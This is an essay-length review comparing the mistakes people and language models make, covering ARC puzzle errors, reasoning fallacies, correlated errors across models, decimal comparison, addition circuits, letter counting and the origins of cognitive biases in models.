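This test is weaker than the one Brown and VanLehn set for subtraction bugs. A bug had to predict a pupil's answers to a whole set of problems, whereas here the language model was given the wrong answer before it proposed a program. Typically, two different programs reproduced the same answer. A match therefore shows that a simple rule could have led to the answer, not that the person or model followed that rule. Any truly strange errors are probably among the roughly half that no program reproduced.

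### What the errors have in common

People and models both oversimplified. Editing programs in this way tends to shorten them even when the answer is right, so LeGris and colleagues also ran the procedure on correct answers as a baseline. On the 400 shared puzzles, programs for people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, a difference of about 14 percentage points. On a smaller set of puzzles, the difference for the models ranged from about 12 points for Qwen3.5-27B to 29 points for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

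About 21% of the human errors that a program reproduced matched a rule that worked for only some of the examples. For the models, the figure was between 20% and 40%. People and models also shared the same most common type of error, which was doing the right thing based on the wrong feature, like colouring a shape red because it is on the right instead of because it is rare. This type accounted for 45% of people's errors and between 43% and 64% of the models'.

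Rules that fitted every example produced 1.7% of the human errors and between 3.0% and 6.7% of the models' errors. These answers are wrong only because the puzzle's designer intended a different rule. As with Kripke's "quaddition", the examples alone don't determine which rule is correct.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to guess whether a person or a model had made an error, based on which operations the error's program had added or removed. They scored the classifiers on 56 puzzles that people and every version of the models had got wrong at least once. A score of 0.7 means that, given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifier correctly identifies the model's error 70% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5.

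The scores were between 0.68 and 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, which was less accurate than people. They were between 0.57 and 0.63, not reliably above chance, for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, which were more accurate than people. The clues were slight. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in 10–16% of each model's errors and about 5% of people's. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step.

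This doesn't show that stronger models' errors are the same as people's. On those puzzles, people made only 144 errors and Qwen3.5-27B only 112, and counting operations is a crude way to describe a program. The classifiers' data also excluded the errors that no program could reproduce.

### The same shortcuts on different puzzles

One might expect people and models that make similar errors to find the same puzzles hard, but mostly they don't. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by how often people solved them, did the same for each version of the models, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Between people and models, it was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between the models, it was 0.49 to 0.82. (Three of the six pairs of models compare GPT-OSS-120B with itself at different levels of effort, which may account for the highest figures.)

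A shortcut causes errors only on problems where it fails. A neighbour with the same habit as Norman's driver but a different road home would make the same slip on a different errand.

A person and a model can make the same type of mistake on different puzzles. Suppose both accept the first simple rule that fits most of the examples. The person sees coloured shapes and may notice their positions first. The model writes its grids as rows of digits and may be quicker to notice a number that doubles. If the correct shape happens to be on the right in the first two examples, the person will be wrong and the model may be right. If some number happens to double, the model may be wrong and the person right. The two look identical when we sort the errors by type, since each relied on the wrong feature once, but they made no errors on the same puzzle.

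This is only a possible explanation, but it fits the extra arithmetic in the models' errors. LeGris and colleagues conclude more generally that people and models may tend to try different kinds of rules.

So Schneier and Sanders seem to be right that models fail where people wouldn't expect it. But the failures don't appear to be random, since different models find the same puzzles hard. GPT-4's trouble with ciphers also looked arbitrary until McCoy and colleagues noticed that it depended on how common the shift and the answer were.

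ARC can't show whether models make absurd mistakes on very easy questions, because its puzzles are not easy for people. Hu and colleagues' questions, such as the one about the car wash, are a better test because most people would presumably get them right. Some models often got them wrong, which supports the idea that models make weird mistakes. But Hu and colleagues wrote the questions as traps, so the results don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

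### Fallacies that a theory predicts

Instead of working backwards from wrong answers, researchers can start with a theory of human reasoning and check whether models make the mistakes it predicts. One such theory is the erotetic theory of reasoning, developed by the philosopher Philipp Koralus and others. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions". Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, explain it with a card problem:

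- Your hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack.
- Your hand contains an ace.
- What, if anything, follows?

Most people conclude that there is a queen. This is a fallacy, because the hand could consist of a king, a jack and an ace.

According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about whether the hand has an ace and a queen or a king and a jack. They then treat "there is an ace" as the answer, settle on the ace-and-queen hand, and conclude that there is a queen. If they had asked whether a king-and-jack hand could also contain an ace, they would have had another possibility to consider and wouldn't have drawn that conclusion.

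The same procedure often gives the right answer. If someone knows that a hand with an ace must also have a king, and then learns that there is an ace, they correctly conclude that there is a king. Like Dell's model of speech, the theory explains both successes and errors with one process. A system could therefore learn human fallacies from text that contains mostly good reasoning, because in learning to reason well in the ordinary human way, it would also learn the fallacies.

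In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested this on 61 problems. When they asked what followed, GPT-3 gave the predicted wrong answer to 18% of the problems and GPT-4 to 34%. When they asked whether the fallacious conclusion followed, the rate rose only from 18% for GPT-3 to 20% for GPT-4.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, ran a much larger test. They used a computer version of the theory to generate 383 problems with a predicted fallacy, and set them in invented scenarios, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They gave the problems to 38 models, from small ones to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each model, they calculated

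$$\text{fallacy rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that the theory predicts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

and compared it with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Higher-rated models tended to have a higher fallacy rate, with a rank correlation of 0.36. If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would turn up less than 3% of the time.

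That trend is modest, has many exceptions, and concerns only the share of wrong answers that are predicted fallacies. If two models each commit 20 predicted fallacies, but one gives 200 wrong answers and the other 100, their rates are 10% and 20%. Richardson and colleagues found no reliable sign that higher-rated models committed more fallacies in total. More surprisingly, the higher-rated models weren't more accurate on these problems either.

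The theory also makes a more specific prediction. If people hear about the ace first, there isn't yet a question for it to answer, so they should fall for the fallacy less often, and they do. In a separate experiment, Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises for the models, which significantly reduced the number of fallacies for most of them. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies became correct answers, an improvement that being bad at logic would not by itself explain.

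Richardson and colleagues didn't give the 383 problems to people, so they compared the models' errors with those a theory predicts people would make. Not every comparison shows stronger models erring more like people. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the most accurate models matched people less well.

### Did people and models take the same test?

Comparing the kinds of mistakes people and models make can mislead if one group gets help that the other doesn't. The best-known dispute about this concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", where "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". To test a model, researchers give it the sentence up to a verb and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right form, such as "holds", or the wrong one, "hold".

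The dispute began with *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), which studied Italian speakers and an older kind of language model. The researchers found that the model relied on very few of its units to track whether a distant noun was singular or plural. While those units were tracking "keys", they couldn't also track "man", so the researchers expected the model to have trouble with the inner verb, "holds". They then tested whether people had the same difficulty.

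People and the model both had trouble with the same part of the sentence. The model did much worse, choosing the right verb less often than chance, while people still chose it more often than chance.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On short sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made almost no errors with the inner verb, fewer than people had in earlier research. But when a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" separated "man" from "holds", and the other two nouns were plural, the models usually chose "hold". Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models lacked people's ability to process nested structures.

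*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen made up for the training that only the people had received by putting several example sentences before each test sentence. With these examples, Chinchilla, a larger model, did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training.

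Chinchilla's size might have helped too, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, but without examples it did no better than chance on the hard sentences. Examples might teach a model the task instead of revealing what it can already do, but the same could be said of the people's training.

The ARC comparison avoids part of this problem. People received feedback after each attempt at a puzzle and the models didn't, so LeGris and colleagues used only people's first attempts when they compared the two. But people worked with coloured grids on a screen, while the models had to write the grids as numbers. This difference in format may partly explain why some puzzles were hard for people but not for models, or the reverse.

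### Mistakes that models share

Models agree with one another about which puzzles are hard, and they often give the same wrong answers too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models answering questions with four options, the rate was 60%, compared with a third if models picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

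Models from the same company, or with the same design, agreed more. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that models' wrong answers were correlated, and used the correlations to sort models into families.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that is right but counts as wrong. Exam writers also make wrong options tempting, and these might attract people just as often. Kim and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, so the 60% doesn't show that models share more mistakes than people do.

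Other evidence suggests that people's answers vary more than models' do. Eisape and colleagues found that, on most of the syllogisms people got wrong, the wrong answers differed considerably from person to person, apart from a few fallacies that nearly everyone shared. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's.

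Asking several models and taking the most common answer helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so on about 14% of the questions a correct answer lost the vote.

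Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Copies of a single model have even more in common, because they have the same weights and so the same built-in errors. A company can serve millions of users with such copies.

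Suppose 1,000 clerks each mishandle 2% of forms, but they have trouble with different forms. About 20 of them would get any particular form wrong, and someone whose form was mishandled could try another clerk. A model that always mishandles the same 2% of forms has the same error rate, but every copy of it will get those forms wrong, so trying another copy won't help.

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If all the firms used one model and ranked applicants identically, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable, and human recruiters would also agree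 about many applicants, so the 20% doesn't measure how many people the models wrongly rejected.

People don't make mistakes independently either. Anchoring pulls most people's estimates toward a number they have just seen, and pupils who learn from the same examples can learn the same faulty method. But a teacher has to correct the method one pupil at a time, while a developer who corrects a model's weights can replace every copy.

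## When a person and a model make the same mistake, is the cause the same?

Norman's driver, who went home instead of to the fish store, made that mistake for several reasons. Years of driving home had created a habit, and that day the habit was stronger than the intention to turn off. The errand also made the mistake more likely, because most of the route was the road home. "The cause" could therefore mean how the driver acquired the tendency, what process produced the error, or what about the task led to it.

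A person and a model could share one of these causes but not the others. For example, both might be misled by the same detail in a question after learning to rely on it in different ways. Researchers can't tell which causes are shared from matching wrong answers alone, so they have also looked inside models.

### Soup on the table

A bowl of soup is on the table, and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? It should get colder, since it isn't on the stove, but people often choose "warmer". In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave questions like this to 142 people and 46 language models.

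The scenarios fell into 11 categories, which covered changes to objects, movement and directions. In each category, one form left out the outcome, as in the soup question, and the other gave the outcome but left out an earlier detail, such as where the soup was. Participants always chose between two options, so guessing would score 50% on average.

People averaged 71%. They did well when the soup was on the stove but often failed when it was on the table, even though the two questions seem to need the same knowledge. When told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, they usually chose the correct answer, the table. In a further experiment that changed only what was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

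To test whether such errors were careless slips, the researchers had a second group of participants retry the questions they had got wrong later in the session. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.) Accuracy on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and people even wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Some of the errors may have been slips, but the correlation would be much lower if most were lapses of attention.

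Gemma-4-12b, a mid-sized model from Google, matched people best. For each category and form, Studdiford and Lupyan compared people's accuracy with how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the wrong one. The correlation across the 22 combinations was 0.89. People and the model both did worse, for example, when an event in the story had no effect on the object in question. The match was looser within a category. The correlation was 0.40 in the experiment with coffee and stew, which varied single words.

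gemma-4-12b got only 61% right, fewer than people did. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both matched people less well because they avoided many of people's mistakes. So the close resemblance is to a weaker model, and the strongest models seem to be moving away from it.

### Finding the parts responsible

To find out what produced the match, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, which are components that move information from one place in the text to another. (The paper often calls them neurons.) They sorted the heads like this:

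1. They gave the model a scenario, such as one in which a painting is north of Ali, and recorded how far it favoured the right answer.
2. They changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "painting" to "mountain", and ran the model again. Then they copied one head's output from this second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference moved.
3. They did the same with a change that reverses the right answer, such as "north" to "south".
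4. They repeated this for every head, using 2,730 pairs of scenarios in all.

Heads that had more effect when the painting became a mountain are content-sensitive, while those that had more effect when north became south are abstract, because they respond to the relation and very little to the things related.

The models contained both content-sensitive and abstract heads. The activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get right than that of the abstract heads. The researchers then switched heads off by setting their output to zero. When they switched off content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads. The same held when they combined the results from 15 models.

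Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns. A model responds to the whole situation instead of extracting a rule about stoves and applying it to whatever is on the table. Stew plus a stove is a familiar situation in which food gets hot.

Some of this result follows from the definitions. An abstract head is one whose output hardly changes when "painting" becomes "mountain", so it could never explain why people do better with mountains. But the link between content-sensitive heads and people doesn't follow from the definitions, because those heads could have responded to such details in ways unrelated to people's behavior. A bigger worry is that switching off content-sensitive heads may damage the model generally. These heads tend to sit in earlier layers, which later layers depend on, and switching them off reduced the model's accuracy more than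 switching off random heads did. A model with its early processing broken would probably stop resembling people whatever those heads had been doing.

### What this shows about people

Nobody can copy the activity of one part of a person's brain from one question to another, so the claim about people is an inference. People and models make similar errors, and the source of those errors in models is known, so the source in people may be similar.

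A good causal model of the world could lead people to the same answers. Storytellers don't usually mention a stove for no reason, so someone who hears that Ali turned it on may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, and answer "warmer". The same person knows that people seldom heat coffee on a stove, so they are less likely to connect the stove with the drink in the coffee story. Like pattern matching, this reasoning depends on content, but it uses an understanding of stoves, stew and what Ali wants. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people who answered "warmer" where the stew was at the end. If they say it was on the stove, they filled in a step that the story left out, and it seems harsh to call their answer an error.

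The results for directions also only partly fit the theory. The paper suggests that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people don't think in compass points, while Chicago brings to mind an outdoor one, where north and south are fixed. This fits the scores for north and south, which were 58% for nearby things and 64% for distant ones. But an indoor scene should also make "in front of" and "behind" easier, and people scored lower on these for nearby things (67%) than for distant ones (75%). The paper's discussion reports this result backwards.

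Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. They don't claim that people lack abstract models of the world, since a person can step back and see the mistake. They also checked whether some participants had used a chatbot to answer, which would have made people's answers look more like the models' than they really were, and found no sign of it.

So the same details mislead people and models. The parts of the models that respond to those details help produce the human-like answers. People plausibly use a similar process, and the retest makes inattention a poor explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are matching patterns or making a sensible guess about what Ali is doing. People and models also acquired the tendency differently. People have cooked and eaten stew, while a model has learned from what people write about it, so it might reproduce their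 expectations without the process behind them.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

Some children who are learning decimals read the digits after the point as a whole number, so they say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9. Lauren Resnick and colleagues described this rule in 1989, along with an opposite one. Other children learn that hundredths are smaller than tenths and decide that a number with more decimal places must be smaller. They get 9.11 and 9.9 right, but they say that 9.46 is smaller than 9.3. Both rules are bugs, like the ones in subtraction, and a teacher can identify them from a child's answers to a few well-chosen pairs.

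Language models became notorious for a similar error in 2024. Steinhardt works with colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. In a talk that year, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, he includes the error among several puzzling behaviours they had studied with a tool called Monitor. Monitor shows which of a model's neurons, the small units that do much of its calculation, are most active on a given question, and groups them by what they seem to respond to.

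When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrongly said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, the active groups included neurons for dates, such as that of the September 11 attacks, and neurons for Bible verses. This would explain the error, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Suppressing these neurons led the model to give the right answer.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Another language model wrote the descriptions of the neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automatic measures. Even so, a neuron labeled "Bible verses" may respond to any pair of numbers with a mark between them. Suppressing neurons is also an imprecise test when there are only two possible answers, since almost any disturbance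 might switch the model from one to the other. The explanation would be more convincing if suppressing equally active neurons with other labels left the error in place, and if suppressing the "Bible verses" neurons fixed it for many pairs of numbers without changing answers that were already right.

Another experiment on the same model casts doubt on both the children's rule and the Bible verses as explanations. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested five pairs of decimals in a question-and-answer format. A child who reads the digits after the point as a whole number should get all five wrong.

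| Pair | Child who uses the whole-number rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Wrong | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Wrong | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Wrong | Right |

The model got only two wrong, so it wasn't following the children's rule. It wasn't consistently reading the numbers as dates or verses either, since 8.12 and 3.25 could also be read that way and it got those right. The attacks of September 2001 may make it more likely to read 9.11 as a date, but that wouldn't explain its mistake with 10.11.

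The model also answered the question about 9.8 and 9.11 correctly when Sandoval used a plainer format that ended in "Answer:". I doubt a child's belief about decimals would depend on that. The paper reports 1,000 runs for each format, but at a temperature of zero they are little more than one run repeated, and five pairs are very few. I would trust the table as a counterexample to simple explanations, but not for much more.

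The other popular explanation is the way text is split into tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that programs often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so the model compares 11 with 9, which is very close to what the children do. But the paper doesn't test this, and if token splitting fully explained the mistake, Llama should have got the other pairs wrong too.

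*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives some evidence of how Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, compares numbers when it gets them right. Some of its neurons each make a comparison only when the numbers fall within particular ranges, and later neurons combine these comparisons into a single signal for whether one number is larger. A system built this way could plausibly fail on a few pairs and succeed on others that look just like them, as Llama did, whereas a child using a single wrong rule should fail on all of them.

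People find it harder to compare numbers that are close together, and take longer over 71 and 72 than over 21 and 79. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that closeness made little difference to the mistakes of Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the model was comparing digits more than sizes. This result may not extend to other models, since *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 made more errors when the numbers were close.

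Yuchi and colleagues tested seven small models on pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models chose the larger number only 50–70% of the time, little better than guessing for most of them. Yet when the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state, it picked out the larger number more than 90% of the time. The models contained the information but failed to use it in their answers. A child who believes that 9.11 is larger probably doesn't also have the correct ranking in mind, although nobody can run the same test on a child.

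On decimals, the children and the model probably reach the wrong answer by different processes. The question misleads both because the shorter number's digits after the decimal point look smaller. If Transluce is right, they may also have acquired the error in a similar way, with children misapplying the order of whole numbers and the model misapplying the order of dates or verses. Most of these experiments used small models, and none tested the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models still get the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 wrong.

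### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn at school to add the units first, write down the last digit of that sum and carry the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, gets the right answer in a different way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside the model when it adds 36 and 59.

Researchers studied how a model adds 36 and 59 by replacing parts of it with a more readable copy. The copy is built from features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something a person can recognise. The researchers traced which features affected which others and found two routes that run at the same time. One route leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other leads from features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 to a feature for "the sum ends in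 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The route for the last digit works like an addition table that the model has memorised, and people memorise one too. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses the table's entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, the model used it to predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the entry does what its label suggests.

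The school method and the parallel routes can give the same wrong answers for different reasons. This table works out some examples for 36 + 59:

| Wrong answer | With the school method | With parallel routes |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | The person forgot to carry the 1 | The estimate was too low, such as 89 |
| 94 | The person remembered 6 + 9 as 14 | The model's table gave the wrong last digit |
| 105 | The person carried 2 instead of 1 | The estimate was too high, such as 101 |
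| 815 | The person wrote the whole 15 in the units place | Very unlikely, because 815 is nowhere near 92 |

We therefore can't learn much about the method from a single answer of 85. We could learn more from a longer test, like the one for 47 + 38. Someone who forgets to carry will give answers that are too low by ten, while a system that estimates imprecisely should be too high about as often as too low.

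No one has published that test for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues traced only a correct sum. The nearest evidence comes from Levy and Geva, who had Llama 3 8B add several numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. The model could be computing the last digit reliably and estimating the rest less accurately, but a lost carry could also produce these errors.

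People and models differ less sharply than the two methods suggest. Plenty of adults would add 36 and 60 and take off 1. Most would also reject 815 at a glance, so they have a rough sense of the answer's size. And a model that writes out its working can follow the school method line by line. A missing carry would then appear in its text just as it does in a child's exercise book. The tracing by Lindsey and colleagues applies to a model that answers at once. They say their method gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then their diagrams simplify what happens.

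### The wrong explanation for the right sum

After the model correctly answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It said it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This account was wrong, because the tracing showed the same parallel routes as before.

People make this mistake too. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers chose the stockings on the right and then gave reasons that had nothing to do with position. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such experiments give an explanation that is common in their culture, such as better quality, instead of looking inward and reporting what they find. Lindsey and colleagues explain the model's answer similarly. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it learned to add through a separate process that didn't teach it to describe its own method.

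Of the matched errors, this one may have the most similar cause in people and models. In both cases, one process produces the choice or the sum, and another produces the explanation, relying on what people usually say. The question "How did you get that?" can lead to this error because a ready-made answer exists. But shoppers presumably could have noticed the position of the stockings, whereas it isn't clear that a model has any access to its own features. The comparison also rests on one exchange with one small model, and on Nisbett and Wilson's interpretation of what their shoppers were doing, which other psychologists have disputed.

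### Counting letters

Models used to be famously bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation, as with the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", is that models receive text as tokens. Each token is a number that doesn't show its letters, so the model has to learn spelling from other evidence in its training text.

People miss letters as well. In a popular puzzle, people count the Fs in a sentence that includes the word "of" three times. The right answer is six, but many say three because they overlook every "of". In the 1970s, the psychologist Alice Healy asked students to circle each "t" in a passage, and they were especially likely to miss the one in "the". Psychologists call this the missing-letter effect. Healy proposed that readers take in very common words as whole units and move on before they have processed the letters. Others think readers stop noticing small grammatical words once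 they have used them to work out the structure of the sentence.

On Healy's account, the reader and the model make the mistake for very similar reasons. Both process text in units larger than letters and have trouble with questions about what is inside a unit. The remedy for both is to go through the text letter by letter.

A reader has the letters on the page and a language model doesn't, so they should make different mistakes. People who overlook letters, as in the missing-letter effect, count too few, and they do worst with the most common little words. DeepSeek-V3 counted too many Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so it either had the spelling wrong or guessed badly. Models also became known for failing on longer words such as "strawberry", which a reader would rarely get wrong if asked to count carefully. The reader's error is one of attention, while the model's is closer to that of someone who has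 to spell a foreign word after only hearing it.

An anecdote suggests that a model can also get a letter count wrong by misreading the question rather than by miscounting. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce, a letter from the founders*, a reader described asking Llama how many "rs" there are in "berry". It answered zero. The reader used Monitor and found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. This is one question with no controls, so the reader's explanation may not be right.

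It is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still miscount letters when they answer immediately. They have less need to do so, since a reasoning model can spell the word out first and a model with a programming tool can count the letters exactly. Any remaining errors would be more interesting if the model had already spelled the word correctly, because tokenization would then be a poor explanation.

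### Where models' cognitive biases come from

Models also show some of the biases that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. In one test for anchoring, a model decides what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If it chooses a higher share after that question, it has moved towards the anchor, as people do.

Such biases might come from post-training, when people write the example answers and rate the model's replies. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) supported this explanation. It compared base models with versions trained further on instructions, and found little or no bias in the base models but pronounced biases in the others.

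Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from the instructions it is later trained on. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on the collection of instructions that developers had used for it and on the other model's collection. They did this three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases in each resulting model. If the biases come from the instructions, models trained on the same collection should resemble one another more than models that share a base. The reverse should hold if the biases come from pretraining.

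The models' base mattered more than their instructions. The researchers measured how well the models fell into groups on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the groups hardly differ. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instructions gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

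A clear example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's bias score was close to zero before instruction training and 0.50 after. OLMo's also started close to zero but ended at −0.32, the opposite of the human bias. When the researchers swapped the two models' training instructions, most versions of T5 still scored positive and most versions of OLMo still scored negative.

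This rules out the simple explanation that models pick up a bias directly from the examples in their instructions, but it doesn't show that the bias was already there. Both base models scored near zero on this test, so Itzhak and colleagues assume, without having observed it, that pretraining creates a "latent" bias that later training brings out. A score of 0.104 is also low in absolute terms, so the groups overlapped a great deal. T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here includes both.

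Both findings can be true. The later training seems to make the bias visible, and the base model seems to influence which biases appear and in which direction. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Today's post-training is longer and relies more on rewards for correct answers, so it might have a greater influence now.

The experiments examine where the tendency comes from, but they don't show what happens inside the model when a question contains an anchor. People may start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. A model that answers at once doesn't adjust in steps, so it would have to arrive at a similar answer differently. It may have learned from text that a number in a question is often a hint about the answer. People may have learned this too, from years of conversation, but in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment the number came from a wheel of fortune, partly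 so that nobody could reasonably take it as a hint. In the budget test, the person asking picks the number, so treating it as a hint would be fairly sensible. The same higher answer could therefore come from unfinished adjustment in a person and a learned association in a model, or from the same association in both.

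## Does a different mechanism make the comparison only external?

Suppose two pupils both write 63 − 29 = 46. One took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which is a common subtraction bug. The other was daydreaming and copied the answer from a neighbour. Only the first pupil made a mistake in subtraction. The second pupil's error will disappear if the teacher moves that pupil to another desk.

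The best argument for calling the resemblance between people's and models' errors external is that a mistake includes how someone arrived at the answer as well as the answer. A model that gives people's wrong answers because it learned from their writing may be like a pupil who copied a wrong answer without going through the reasoning that produced it. If so, Chacón Sartori's view that human and machine errors have different origins would matter more than any match between the answers.

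### Aunt Bertha's machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave a famous argument of this kind in 1981. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he describes an imaginary machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour:

1. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour.
2. A huge team of programmers records every such conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
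3. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
4. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

Nobody could build this machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{4000}$ strings of 1,000 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

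The argument also applies to errors. If Aunt Bertha thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the machine would type that too, but the mistake would be hers.

Block doesn't think every difference in process matters, though. He also imagines Martians who behave just like people but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He objects that the machine lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, such as general ways of learning and solving problems. He admits he can't say exactly what that richness is.

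So Block's argument counts against language models only if they are more like the machine than the Martians. They memorise some text, but they can't store replies to every possible conversation, and they solve puzzles whose answers they weren't given. Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers by combining a memorised table with an estimate, which is more than looking up a recorded sum.

Some philosophers reject Block's argument itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, his example doesn't show that two systems can behave alike while only one is intelligent.

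### Seven differences between people and models

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to real language models. They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that models do something different at each one:

| Stage | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from their senses and social surroundings | Start from text |
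| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Can't notice uncertainty and must answer |
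| Value | Have something at stake | Have nothing at stake |

One account describes text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which the model repeatedly picks a likely next step. Nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones, so hallucination is an expected result of sampling. A true statement appears only when the likely words happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains the output.

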